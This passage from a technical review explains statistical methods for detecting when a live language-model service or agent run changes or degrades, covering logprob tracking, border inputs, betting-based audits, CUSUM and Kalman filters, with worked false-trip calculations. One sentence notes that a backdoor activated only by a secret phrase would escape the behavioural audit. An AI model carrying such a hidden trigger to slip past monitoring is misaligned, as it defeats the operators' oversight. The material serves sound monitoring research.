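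A one-letter prompt is enough because most alterations affect weights throughout the model, which shifts the probabilities of almost any reply. When Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts, the longest (33 tokens) scored only about one percentage point better than the shortest. Using log probabilities also avoids sampling noise, leaving only the much smaller noise from the serving hardware and software.

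The experimenters mixed their prompts with unrelated user requests in every batch to reproduce that noise. They compared each original model with itself 1,000 times and with each altered copy 1,000 times, using ten replies per prompt from each side. They also ran two other tests for comparison. The first measures accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The second, Model Equality Testing (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025), collects 50-token replies to 25 prompts and checks whether replies from the two models differ from each other, position by position, more than replies from the same model do.

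The table gives each test's area under the ROC curve. This area is the probability that a comparison with an altered copy gives a larger statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

| Test | Area under the curve | 95% interval | Tokens per comparison | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | 48 | $0.14 |
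| MMLU algebra | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | about 220,000 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | about 49,000 | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra test overlap, so either could be more accurate over the whole benchmark. Logprob tracking has a clearer advantage on small changes. Its area was at least 0.9 with only one weight in 1,024 missing, while the algebra test reached that level only with one in 16 missing and Model Equality Testing only with half missing.

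Logprob tracking is also thousands of times cheaper than the algebra test. The yearly costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices and work out to one reply per prompt per hour. At that rate, the ten later replies take ten hours to collect. Collecting ten new replies every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

All three tests had trouble with LoRA. Chauvin and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights of their smallest model. One LoRA step moved them about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step, and 256 LoRA steps moved them only about as far as one ordinary step. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the LoRA add-on, which can only approximate a full update.

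The method has other limits. It works only where the service returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, 23% of reachable endpoints did. It can miss a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes replies end sooner. It also cannot distinguish a new model from new serving software, so each trip needs further investigation.

### From areas to false trips

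Each limit on the monitored statistic has a false-trip rate and a detection rate. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-trip rate for all possible limits, and the area under it, here 0.915, is the average detection rate over false-trip rates from 0 to 100%. A monitor runs at a single point on the curve, where the false-trip rate is close to zero, and an operator cannot calculate the exact rate from the area.

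An hourly monitor makes 8,760 checks a year. At a false-trip rate of 5% per check, about 438 of them trip falsely, often in clusters if successive checks share replies. To limit this to one false trip a year, an operator needs a rate of 1 in 8,760 per check, or about 0.011%. Rates at or below this take up about a nine-thousandth of the graph's width, so the detection rate there barely affects the area under the curve.

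Two hypothetical tests show how much this matters. For the first, every altered copy is equally hard to detect and the statistic is normally distributed. The second always catches 83% of the copies and cannot distinguish the other 17% from the original.

| Imaginary test | Area under the curve | Detection at 5% per check | Detection at 1 in 8,760 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copies equally hard | 0.915 | 62% | 4% |
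| 83% obvious, 17% undetectable | 0.915 | 84% | 83% |

Logprob tracking is probably closer to the second row, because TinyChange contains both ruined models and copies that LoRA barely altered. But Chauvin and colleagues report areas under the ROC curve, not detection rates at a strict limit, and their experiment was too small to set such a limit reliably. At a false-trip rate of 1 in 8,760, or one a year with hourly checks, their 1,000 comparisons of an unchanged model with itself would produce 0.11 false trips on average. Even if none tripped, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate would be 0.3%, or 26 false trips a year. Showing that the rate is below one a year would take about 26,000 independent comparisons without a false trip.

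The number of shuffles also limits how low the false-trip rate can go. With 1,000 shuffles, the real grouping of an unchanged model's replies will by chance give a more extreme result than every shuffle about once in 1,001 checks. An hourly monitor that tripped only in those cases would still have almost nine false trips a year. Getting down to one a year takes at least 8,759 shuffles, which is feasible because 20 replies can be split into two equal groups in 92,378 ways.

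A more basic problem is that the shuffles are valid only if early and late replies from an unchanged model are interchangeable. This was true in the laboratory, where the experimenters drew both groups at random from the same pool. On a live service, a few hours on different chips could make ten consecutive replies resemble each other and differ from the baseline, and the monitor would trip on a temporary spike. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 live endpoints, they replaced the p-value with a much stricter rule. They suggest CUSUM as a possible improvement but tested neither it nor a Kalman filter.

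### Prompts with tied answers

In their 2026 paper on token-efficient detection, Chauvin and colleagues describe a test that needs only the text of the replies. It uses what they call border inputs, prompts for which the model's two top-scoring first tokens are nearly tied.

The section on noise in unchanged models found that a small shift $\varepsilon$ in the log-odds has a signal-to-noise ratio of $\varepsilon\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ per reply. If an update changes the gap between the top two scores by $\delta$, the log-odds change by $\delta/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. The ratio is then

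$$\frac{\delta}{\tau}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which is the two-token case of the paper's general formula. If the scores are exactly tied, $p$ is 0.5 at every temperature, and the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If they are not tied, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially and the ratio falls to zero.

Suppose an update changes the gap by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, detecting the change at three standard errors takes about 360,000 replies to a tied prompt. At a temperature of 0.01, the same update moves the probability from 50% to 73%, and about 42 replies are enough. But if the scores start 0.1 apart, the model gives the top token about 99.995% of the time at this lower temperature, and the update changes that by less than 0.01 percentage points.

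Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties in practice, although in theory these should almost never occur. They attribute the ties to rounding and to noise in the serving system, which can push a near tie either way even at temperature zero. This noise therefore helps the monitor find its prompts, although it complicates other monitors.

To find border inputs, the monitor sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. Three tries per prompt finds them with the fewest requests, unless more than three-quarters of all prompts are border inputs. In nine open models, 20,000 prompts yielded between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model. The search also found at least one border input for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

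The monitor then records 50 baseline replies to each of five border inputs. At every check, it sends each input three more times and calculates the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' old and new shares. If two tokens were evenly split in the baseline, three identical replies give a distance of 0.5 and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. The monitor tracks the average distance over the five inputs. Five inputs with ten replies each did better than one input with 50.

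Chauvin and colleagues ran the new test on the nine models, using a version of TinyChange that included even smaller alterations. It achieved an area under the curve of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero scored 0.61 for about the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The new test scored 0.87 at detecting a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Its $2.20 pays for 15 replies every hour, while the $0.14 for logprob tracking pays for one, so the two costs should not be compared.

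The paper also analyses a simpler rule, which trips if any token appears in the baseline replies or the new ones but not in both. If a model splits its replies evenly between $k$ tokens, the probability of a false trip is at most

$$k\,(r^{n_1} + r^{n_2})$$

for $n_1$ baseline replies and $n_2$ new ones, where $r = (k-1)/k$ is the chance that a single reply does not use a given token. With two tokens, 50 baseline replies and three new ones, this is 25%, because three fair coin tosses all match a quarter of the time. If any of five such prompts can trip the monitor, the rate is 76% per check.

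This rate falls quickly with more replies. With 15 new replies to one prompt, it is about 1 in 16,000, well within an allowance of one false trip a year for hourly checks. An update that resolves the tie in favour of one token would still trip the monitor almost every time. However, these figures assume an even split. If the rarer token normally appears in 10% of replies, it will be absent from all 15 replies 21% of the time, causing a false trip each time.

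The averaged distance cannot meet a strict hourly limit either, at least with three replies per prompt. In an unchanged model with five evenly split prompts, all five give three identical replies about once in 1,024 checks. An update that resolves all five ties produces the same result, unless it introduces a new token. A monitor set to catch such updates therefore has about nine false trips a year if it checks hourly, or one about every three years if it checks daily.

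### Betting on a change

Logprob tracking and border inputs can detect changes no user would notice. An operator may prefer a test that responds only to a particular behaviour and ignores small differences. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents one. The test gives the same prompts to an old and a new version of a model and scores every reply between 0 and 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity. The operator needs access to the old version or saved replies from it.

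The audit treats evidence as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two versions differ. For each prompt, the audit multiplies the wealth by

$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

where $b$ is the old version's score, $b'$ is the new version's score, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance, which is zero in the strictest form of the test. The function $\phi$ is the gambler's strategy. A small neural network chooses it using only earlier batches of replies, so it never sees the results it is betting on. Its values always lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which keeps the wealth above zero.

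If the versions behave alike, $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ have the same average, so the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. If the versions differ, a good strategy makes the gambler's wealth grow exponentially.

For example, suppose the score is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, and $\phi$ is −0.13 for a refusal and 0.13 for an answer. The wealth rises by 26% when only the new version refuses, falls by 26% when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. If both versions refuse 10% of prompts independently, gains and losses are equally common. If the new version's refusal rate rises to 16%, gains occur on 14.4% of prompts and losses on 8.4%. The wealth then grows by about 0.8% per prompt and typically reaches 20 after about 375 prompts, which is less than one day of the 400-prompt panel.

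The audit trips when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable probability of a false trip. An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 guarantees that, if the system has not changed,

$$P\left(\text{wealth ever reaches } \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

For an $\alpha$ of 5%, the limit is 20. The inequality holds because the game is fair. If many gamblers each start with 1 and stop on reaching 20, their average wealth cannot exceed 1, so no more than one in 20 can reach 20. This is true for any number of bets, so the 5% covers the whole run however often the operator looks.

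Ordinary tests no longer guarantee their stated false-positive rate when someone checks repeatedly and stops at the first significant result. Partly for this reason, Xie recommends testing language models with methods that remain valid at any stopping time.

### Detections and false trips in the audit

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models, versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, on unsafe replies to remove their safety training. They made ten altered copies of each, then ran the audit 48 times on every copy, with an $\alpha$ of 5% and up to 2,000 prompts. For Llama 3, the audit detected the copies closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts to detect the more distant ones.

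These copies were made with LoRA, which had been so hard to detect in TinyChange. Their training used a learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, 200 times higher than TinyChange's, and 64 examples per step instead of one. The TinyChange models were therefore probably hard to detect more because their updates were tiny than because they were made with LoRA.

To measure false trips, Richter and colleagues compared two sets of replies from the same model, using up to 4,000 prompts. They ran the audit 24 times on each of the three original models, and it tripped once, on Llama 3. They ran it another 240 times on the ten altered copies of Llama 3, and it tripped twice. In total, it tripped falsely in three of 312 runs, or about 1%, below the guaranteed maximum of 5%. The guarantee also applies to longer runs, but the experiment stopped at 4,000 prompts.

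They also applied the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the accumulated scores after every batch of 25 prompts. It had four false trips in 72 runs, compared with one for the audit on the same data. The difference is in the expected direction, but the numbers are too small to be convincing. In theory the ordinary test should have done much worse, since checking accumulating data 100 times raises the false-trip rate of a simple 5% test of averages to about 37%. It probably did better because both sets of replies answered the same prompts, which made their scores more alike than the test assumes.

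### Allowing small changes

The test deducts the tolerance $\epsilon$ from every bet. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two versions as the largest average difference, $\phi(b)-\phi(b')$, that any permitted network could find. The false-trip guarantee applies to every version whose distance from the original is at most $\epsilon$.

An operator can set the tolerance by measuring a difference it already accepts. Changing Llama 3's temperature and other sampling settings gave a distance of about 0.0038. At that tolerance, the fee divides the gambler's wealth by about four million over 4,000 prompts, so small differences cannot build up into a trip. Richter and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, such as translation and turning code into text. All five copies became more toxic, and the audit detected each in all 24 runs.

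With larger tolerances, the audit correctly stopped tripping on the copies that were within them, except for one copy. At two settings where that copy should have been within the tolerance, the audit tripped in three of 24 runs, or 12.5%. If the true rate were 5%, three or more trips would occur about 12% of the time, so this could be chance. The trips may also have been correct. Other distance estimates in the study kept rising as the network received more data, so the copy's true distance could have been above the tolerance.

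A tolerance can also hide a change that matters. In a test of translation quality, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the difference made by adding worked examples to the prompt. For the smaller Llama 3 this was about 0.0072, and the audit distinguished the model from Aya, a better translator, in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. The larger Llama 3 gained much more from the examples, which raised the tolerance to 0.0604. The audit found no difference between this model and a larger Aya in any of ten runs of up to 600 prompts, even though Aya's average translation score was about 55% higher.

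The audit is also poorly suited to detecting a change that affects very few prompts, such as a backdoor that only a secret phrase activates. Ordinary prompts would almost never trigger the backdoor, so the scores of the two versions would look the same.

### Lifetime guarantees and average run lengths

The audit limits the probability that a false trip ever occurs. CUSUM is certain to trip eventually on an unchanged system, and its average run length was 931 days in the earlier example. A monitor with a 5% lifetime guarantee has at least a 95% chance of never tripping on an unchanged system, so its average run length is infinite.

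The drawback is that the test takes longer to detect a change that comes later. Suppose the 400-prompt panel uses the best fixed bet for detecting a rise in refusals from 10% to 11.5%. If the new version is in place from the first day, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 13 days. But while the system is unchanged, the wealth tends to shrink, because a loss of 8% followed by a gain of 8% is a small net loss. After 100 unchanged days, the wealth has typically fallen by a factor of several billion, and it takes about 107 days to reach 20 once refusals rise. CUSUM's average delay stays at 10.4 days, because its total cannot fall below zero.

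A network that found no difference would bet less and lose less during those 100 days. But the audit trains the network on all past batches together, so the old data would dilute the evidence of a recent change. Improving the strategy cannot remove the problem completely. By Lorden's bound, the worst-case delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, so a rule with an infinite average run length cannot have a finite worst-case delay.

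An operator can avoid the growing delay by starting a new bet every day, as CUSUM in effect does, and tripping when any bet reaches the limit. But each bet has a 5% chance of a false trip, so Lorden's argument guarantees only that the average time before a false trip is at least 20 days. To extend that guarantee to a year, the operator has to raise the limit from 20 to 365.

The lifetime guarantee suits the audit of an announced update, because the operator knows when the change happened and can start the bet that day. The average run length is more useful for continuous monitoring of a service that may change without notice. False-trip risks also add up across audits. If an operator audits twelve updates a year, each with a false-trip risk of up to 5%, harmless updates could cause a false trip as often as every twenty months.

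## Tests inside conversations and agent runs

The experiments in the last section compared one version of a model with another. A system can also go wrong within a single session while the model's weights stay the same. An assistant may misread an early message and build every later answer on the mistake. An agent, a program in which a model works through a task with software tools, may start to receive search results for the wrong question. In both cases the text the model works from has changed, so the system no longer answers a question as it would have at the start of the session.

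A monitor has much less data within a conversation or agent run than from a daily panel. A conversation may last 100 turns and an agent run 30 steps, which leaves few readings to establish what is normal. Each turn also brings a new question, so a series of hard questions can look like a decline in the system's performance.

### An agent with misdirected searches

Barak Or tested an innovation alarm on an agent for *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems*. The agent worked on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need evidence from more than one document, in 120 episodes of 30 steps. At every step it retrieved a passage and updated a vector, a list of numbers that represented its current view of the task. A separate model turned the passage into a vector of the same kind. The innovation was the cosine distance between the agent's vector $x$ and the passage's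 vector $y$,

$$\nu = 1 - \cos(x, y)$$

which is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

The monitor squared each innovation, divided the result by a constant reflecting its usual size, and averaged the last three values. It tripped when this average passed the 95th percentile of normal values. From step 5 onwards, the search tool received a query from a different question, so the agent got genuine passages about the wrong subject. The monitor tripped in 79% of episodes, on average 7.8 steps after the fault began. It tripped in 7% of episodes with a comparison agent that adapted to the bad evidence.

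The comparison agent absorbed the fault just as a Kalman filter's predictions absorb a lasting shift. The normal gain in Or's paper is 0.35, and an agent that closes 35% of the gap at each step has closed 88% of it after five. The passages then match the agent's expectations, even though both are about the wrong subject. The paper also reports how far each agent's vector moved from its starting point, and the comparison agent's moved much further. The starting point works like a fixed baseline, but Or used it only to analyse the results, not to trigger the alarm.

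Despite the title, the monitor is not a fitted Kalman filter, because it does not calculate a gain from the variances of drift and noise or track its own uncertainty. In the paper, Or describes the Kalman framework as a conceptual abstraction. The 79% is evidence about one innovation alarm, so it can't be used to predict how well a true filter would perform.

The 79% figure is also hard to interpret without a false-trip rate, and Or reports none for undisturbed episodes. A 30-step episode contains 28 overlapping three-step averages. If Or set the limit so that 5% of all normal averages lie above it, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false trip in a normal episode is at most $1 - 0.95^{28}$, or 76%. It is at least $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, because ten of the averages share no steps. On the same assumptions, an alarm unaffected by the fault would still trip after step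 5 in 37% to 74% of episodes, so chance could account for much of the 79%.

The 7% for the comparison agent suggests a lower false-trip rate. That agent faced the same limit, so if ordinary noise tripped the alarm in 40% of episodes, the alarm should have tripped far more often for that agent too. The limit may instead be the 95th percentile of the highest averages from each normal episode, in which case false trips would occur in 5% of episodes. But the 7% may also be low because the comparison agent was unusually steady once it had settled on the wrong subject.

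The comparison agent's rate is also a poor guide to the rate for the agent with the full controller, the part of the system that responds to a trip. As Or presents the algorithm, the controller intervenes only after a trip, so all versions of the agent should behave alike until the first trip and trip in the same share of episodes. But the alarm tripped in 79% of episodes with the full controller and in 100% when Or removed either of two recovery functions. The versions must have differed before the first trip in some way that the algorithm does not show. Running the agent with the full controller on undisturbed episodes would measure its rate directly.

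Tripping rarely helped the agent recover. The monitor's score returned to an acceptable level after only 3% of detected faults. When Or removed the agent's fallback method of finding evidence, the agent kept receiving the wrong passages, so the score never returned to an acceptable level.

Agent runs can also cause false trips. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a monitor for changes in an agent's persona that treated automatic messages, such as tool notices, as if a user had written them. These messages triggered false alerts because their technical vocabulary resembled the monitor's examples of bad behaviour. Filtering them out reduced false alerts by an estimated 80% in the developers' own sessions.

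### A hundred turns with known answers

Ali Şenol set a false-trip target and checked alarms against it in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*. The main experiment uses CDR-Stream, a set of 100-turn dialogues about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory procedures and project schedules. At each turn the user reports events, such as a delivery of 40 crates, and asks about the current state. A program keeps the correct tally, so every question has an exact answer.

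Şenol tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B on 30 dialogues each. In twelve of these, the difficulty of the questions stayed the same. In the other eighteen, the questions became harder at scheduled turns, and in six of those they later became easier again. Şenol ran every dialogue both with the full transcript, including the model's own earlier answers, and with only the new message and a correct summary of the current state.

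When given the full transcript, all three models' accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. This happened even in the dialogues where the questions stayed easy, where models given the summary still answered 82% to 86% of questions correctly after turn 20. The summary is shorter than the transcript, leaves out the model's earlier mistakes and is always correct, so the comparison does not show which of these differences matters most.

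A live service has no answer key, so Şenol looked for warning signs in the text itself. Three of the measures were consistency (whether repeated answers agree), logical coherence (whether successive steps of the reasoning avoid contradicting each other) and stability (whether repeated replies have similar wording). For GPT-4o-mini with the full transcript, they changed as follows:

| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
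|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Logical coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Stability rose as accuracy collapsed. Şenol's explanation is that a model that misunderstands the task can still reason coherently from that misunderstanding and give the same wrong answer every time. An alarm for erratic replies would miss this failure, however well the operator set its threshold.

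### Five detectors on one conversation

Şenol applied five standard detectors to 20-turn averages of these measures: CUSUM, its close relative Page–Hinkley, EWMA, and two methods from machine learning, DDM and ADWIN. DDM trips when the error rate rises well above its lowest level so far, and ADWIN compares the older and newer parts of a window of adjustable length. Şenol calibrated the limits so that false trips would occur in at most 5% of dialogues, and counted a detection if the alarm tripped within 33 turns of a scheduled change.

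This calibration failed when the models saw the full transcript. Accuracy collapsed even in the dialogues meant to show normal behaviour, so for most detector settings no limit on accuracy met the 5% target. The other measures caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes. Accuracy began to decline at the first turn, which left no normal period to use as a baseline.

The dialogues with summaries avoid this problem, because only the scheduled changes remain. These changes are not drift by the definition in the first section, since the questions change and the system does not. They still work as a positive control, because Şenol knew when each one happened. Şenol developed the alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models. CUSUM on accuracy detected 6 of 18 changes with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma.

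A simple threshold on logical coherence tripped more often. For Llama, it tripped in 11 of the 18 dialogues with a change (61%) and 6 of the 12 without one (50%), so a trip was almost no evidence of a change. For Gemma, it tripped in 16 of the 18 with a change (89%) and 3 of the 12 without one (25%). That gap is too large to attribute to chance, so coherence did carry some information about difficulty. But Gemma's false-trip rate was still five times the target, which means that a limit from one model did not suit another.

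Some of CUSUM's failures came from the design of the monitor. It used 20-turn averages and skipped the first 20 of them, so it could not trip before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a CUSUM on the individual scores, with a fixed baseline from turns 1 to 30. On accuracy, it caught 14 of 18 changes for Llama and 15 of 18 for Gemma, but it also tripped in 3 of Llama's 12 dialogues without a change. Şenol designed this version after seeing the first results, so it still needs to be tested on new data. Scoring accuracy also requires the correct answers, which a live service lacks. Scoring coherence does not, but on coherence the new CUSUM caught only 5 changes for Llama and 8 for Gemma, and when both alarms tripped, the coherence alarm usually tripped later.

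Şenol's implementation of ADWIN also had a bug. It left out part of the formula for its limit and never tripped. Fixing the bug did not change the conclusions, but an operator who sees no trips can't tell from that alone whether the detector is broken or the system is healthy. Şenol advises operators to show that a detector can trip on streams of the intended length before they rely on it.

A separate experiment included a change that does count as drift. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4 Scout and Mistral-7B worked on 48 school mathematics problems that the user revealed piece by piece. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of them when given only the user's messages, and 69% when also given its own earlier replies. Şenol then lined up completed sessions, switching from those without earlier replies to those with them, to simulate a developer changing how the service handles history. With a 5% false-trip rate, no combination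 of detector and measure caught the switch in more than 6.7% of replays, only slightly better than an alarm that tripped at random.

### How much one conversation can reveal

A single conversation may contain too little evidence to detect drift. Şenol calculates the smallest drop in accuracy that a 20-turn average can reliably detect. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly. Each answer scores 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the average of 20 answers has a standard deviation of 0.4/√20, or about 9 percentage points.

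For a 5% chance of a false trip at one check, the limit has to be 1.645 standard deviations below normal, at about 65%. For an 80% chance of a detection, the average after the drop has to centre 0.84 of its own standard deviations below that limit, at 56%. The smallest drop that meets both conditions is therefore 24 points. The general formula is

$$\delta \ge \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_{\beta}\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}$$

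where $\alpha$ is the false-trip rate, $\beta$ is the detection rate, the $z$ values are the corresponding points of the normal distribution, and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations of one answer before and after the drop. $W$ is the number of turns in the average, and $m$ is the number of conversations that the monitor pools at each turn.

A monitor that checks at every turn needs a stricter limit. Şenol divides the 5% equally among the 67 checks from turn 34 to turn 100, which raises the smallest detectable drop to 38 points. This is somewhat too cautious, because neighbouring averages overlap and tend to trip together. Şenol also simulated the actual detectors, with a deadline of 33 turns. The smallest drops they caught 80% of the time were larger still:

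| Conversations pooled | Formula, one check | Formula, 67 checks | Simulated detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | 38 points | about 50 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 9 points | 10 points |

The scheduled changes in Şenol's dialogues lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30 points, so the detectors were unlikely to catch them in a single conversation.

The formula covers only averages over a fixed window, and CUSUM can do better. Suppose an operator knows both the normal accuracy and the size of the drop, and allows false trips in 5% of 100-turn conversations. The best possible CUSUM then takes an average of about 22 turns to detect a fall from 80% to 50%, and about 40 for a fall from 80% to 60%. Even with this knowledge, the operator would often detect the smaller drop only after Şenol's 33-turn deadline.

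When Şenol pooled six dialogues at a time, CUSUM on accuracy detected all three kinds of scheduled change in both Llama and Gemma. But each model had only two pooled streams without a change, and CUSUM tripped falsely on one of those four. Even if neither of two streams trips, the false-trip rate could be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. With twelve streams and no trips, it could still be as high as 22%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no more than 5%, a tester needs 59 streams without a trip.

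An average over pooled conversations can show that a service handles long transcripts badly or that an update has made every session worse, but it can't identify a single conversation in which the assistant misread the second message. To detect that, Şenol suggests asking the model the same question again without the history and comparing the answers, though this method still needs testing.

### The start of a hallucination

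Itkin's hallucination detectors, which an earlier section compared with Lorden's bound, look for a change within a single answer. Itkin tested them on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. Of its 2,700 test answers, 943 contain at least one such passage. The best detector uses a neural network that takes the tokens in order and uses the 33 measurements of each to estimate the odds that it belongs to a hallucination. A CUSUM then adds up the logarithms of these odds, less an allowance. Itkin calls this a learned CUSUM, because the network learns from examples how much evidence each token provides.

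Itkin set every detector to one false trip per 100 tokens of sound text:

| Detector | Mean delay when it caught the hallucination | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Neural network with a simple threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Neural network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The learned CUSUM was almost three times as fast as the linear classifier, mostly because it scored each token better. Switching to decision trees, which have no memory, cut the delay by 13 tokens. Adding a CUSUM to the trees cut it by another 4.5, and replacing them with the neural network cut it by a further 1.9, which is within the margin of error.

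The delays cover only the hallucinations that each detector caught, and the fastest detector caught the fewest. When Itkin counted every miss as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the average rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. These figures imply that around 70 tokens remained after a typical missed hallucination began. A random alarm that tripped once every 100 tokens on average would have about an even chance of tripping within those 70 tokens, and when it did, the average delay would be 31 tokens. The linear classifier was about as slow as this random alarm, while the learned CUSUM was clearly faster. Itkin compares the detectors only with one another and with the theoretical bound.

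One false trip per 100 tokens would also be far too many for most services. The answers average about 120 tokens, so if every token is equally likely to cause a false trip, about 70% of sound answers will contain at least one. Itkin notes that keeping false trips to 1% of answers would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens. By Lorden's formula, this lower rate doubles the shortest possible delay, because the logarithm of 10,000 is twice that of 100. The lowest rate Itkin tests is one per 200 tokens.

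In Itkin's model of the data, hallucinations last 11 tokens on average, so a typical one has already ended when the learned CUSUM trips. The trip may still warn the reader in time, but it comes too late to stop the false statement.

A persistence rule does not solve this. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a monitor tripped only after 1, 16 or 64 suspicious tokens in a row, with the threshold adjusted each time to keep false alarms at 5%. Requiring a longer run allowed a lower threshold, so the monitor marked more tokens as suspicious, but the first alarm came no earlier because the monitor had to wait for the run to finish.

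### Kalman filters on model outputs

No published study appears to have measured how often a true Kalman filter trips falsely on the outputs of an unchanged language model. Han and colleagues counted a Kalman filter's false trips, but on models that forecast quantities such as weather and traffic. The studies that apply Kalman filters to language models use them for other purposes.

In *Reasoning as a Dynamical System*, Abbas follows a model's reasoning step by step. A second model scores each step, and a particle filter infers from the scores whether the reasoning is proceeding normally, has reached an insight or is backtracking. The particle filter tracks many guesses about the sequence of these three modes. Once a guess fixes the modes, the rest of the problem is linear, and the method solves it exactly with a Kalman filter.

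On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the filter's area under the ROC curve was 0.850, similar to that of other strong methods. Its main advantage was more accurate confidence estimates, which were off by 11 percentage points on average, compared with about 31 for the methods that ranked answers best. It could also predict whether an answer would be correct with 12% of the steps still to go, on average, and with no loss of accuracy. Abbas's abstract gives no false-trip rate or detection delay. The area under the curve doesn't determine the false-trip rate, for the reasons given in the last section, and an average error of 11 points is too large to guarantee a rate of 5%.

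Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, use a Kalman filter to find where a team of agents went wrong. They divide a run into stages, such as retrieval, reasoning and the final response, and model how variation passes from one stage to the next:

$$s_k = F_k s_{k-1} + B_k u_k + d_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = C_k s_k + v_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the hidden state at stage $k$, $u_k$ is the information supplied to that stage, $d_k$ is the effect of any fault that enters there, and $y_k$ is a measurement of the stage's output. The terms $w_k$ and $v_k$ are the drift and noise of the ordinary Kalman filter. When the state is hidden, a Kalman filter followed by a backward pass through the run estimates it from fault-free examples. Many earlier runs supply examples of the same stages, which partly makes up for the shortage of data in a single session.

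For a failed run, the method looks for the fault that best explains the pattern of unusual outputs. On one set of tool-use tasks, it picked the right step 37.5% of the time, compared with 11.7% for random guessing and 16.5% for the best of three methods that prompted GPT-5.5. Its accuracy fell to 27.6% when Zhang and colleagues removed the link between stages, so modelling how errors spread helped. Because the method starts from a run that has already failed, its accuracy does not show how often it would raise an alarm on a healthy one.

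Liu (2026), in *ADE-PRF*, ran a Kalman filter on live agents for 15 days to forecast each agent's health score eight hours ahead. The score ranged from 0 to 100 and combined 20 signals, some of which measured the computer rather than the model's answers. A simpler exponential method beat the Kalman filter in every comparison, with an average error of 1.2 points. Liu reports that the filter tended to predict a steady or rising score when the score fell. The exponential method predicted the direction of change correctly 76.8% of the time, but the score fell in 76.8% of cases, so a rule that always predicted a fall would have matched it. The trial recorded only two periods of degradation, too few to estimate a detection rate.

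A false-trip rate can also come from theory. *CENTRY* (2026) derives one for a settled Kalman filter that monitors AI risk. The theorem assumes that, while nothing is wrong, the filter's estimate $\mu_t$ varies around a constant mean $\bar z$ according to

$$\mu_t - \bar z = a\,(\mu_{t-1} - \bar z) + \xi_t$$

where the $\xi_t$ are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma_\mu$. The estimate then has a standard deviation of $\sigma_\mu/\sqrt{1-a^2}$, and the share of checks on which it lies above a limit $b$ is

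$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{(b - \bar z)\sqrt{1-a^2}}{\sigma_\mu}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For the 400-prompt panel's filter, with a gain of 0.095 and independent readings, $a$ is 0.905 and $\sigma_\mu$ is 0.095 sigma. The estimate then has a standard deviation of 0.22 sigma and exceeds the level alarm's limit of 0.61 sigma on about 0.3% of checks. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5, the $\xi_t$ are no longer independent and the false-trip rate rises to about 4.7%, fifteen times the formula's figure. Readings within a conversation are likely to be correlated because every answer depends on the same growing transcript.

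## What monitoring of live services has found

Usually only the provider of a live service can tell whether the system has changed, and sometimes even the provider doesn't know. Outside observers can therefore count a monitor's trips but can rarely tell which are false. The total is still an upper limit on the number of false trips.

A 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4 got much worse at recognising prime numbers between March and June. Many people took this as proof that ChatGPT was deteriorating, but in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou suggests that this is an oversimplification and that it is very difficult to say in general whether the models are getting better or worse. The study compared two openly different versions, so it showed how much an update can change a model, but not whether a service changes when it is supposed to be fixed.

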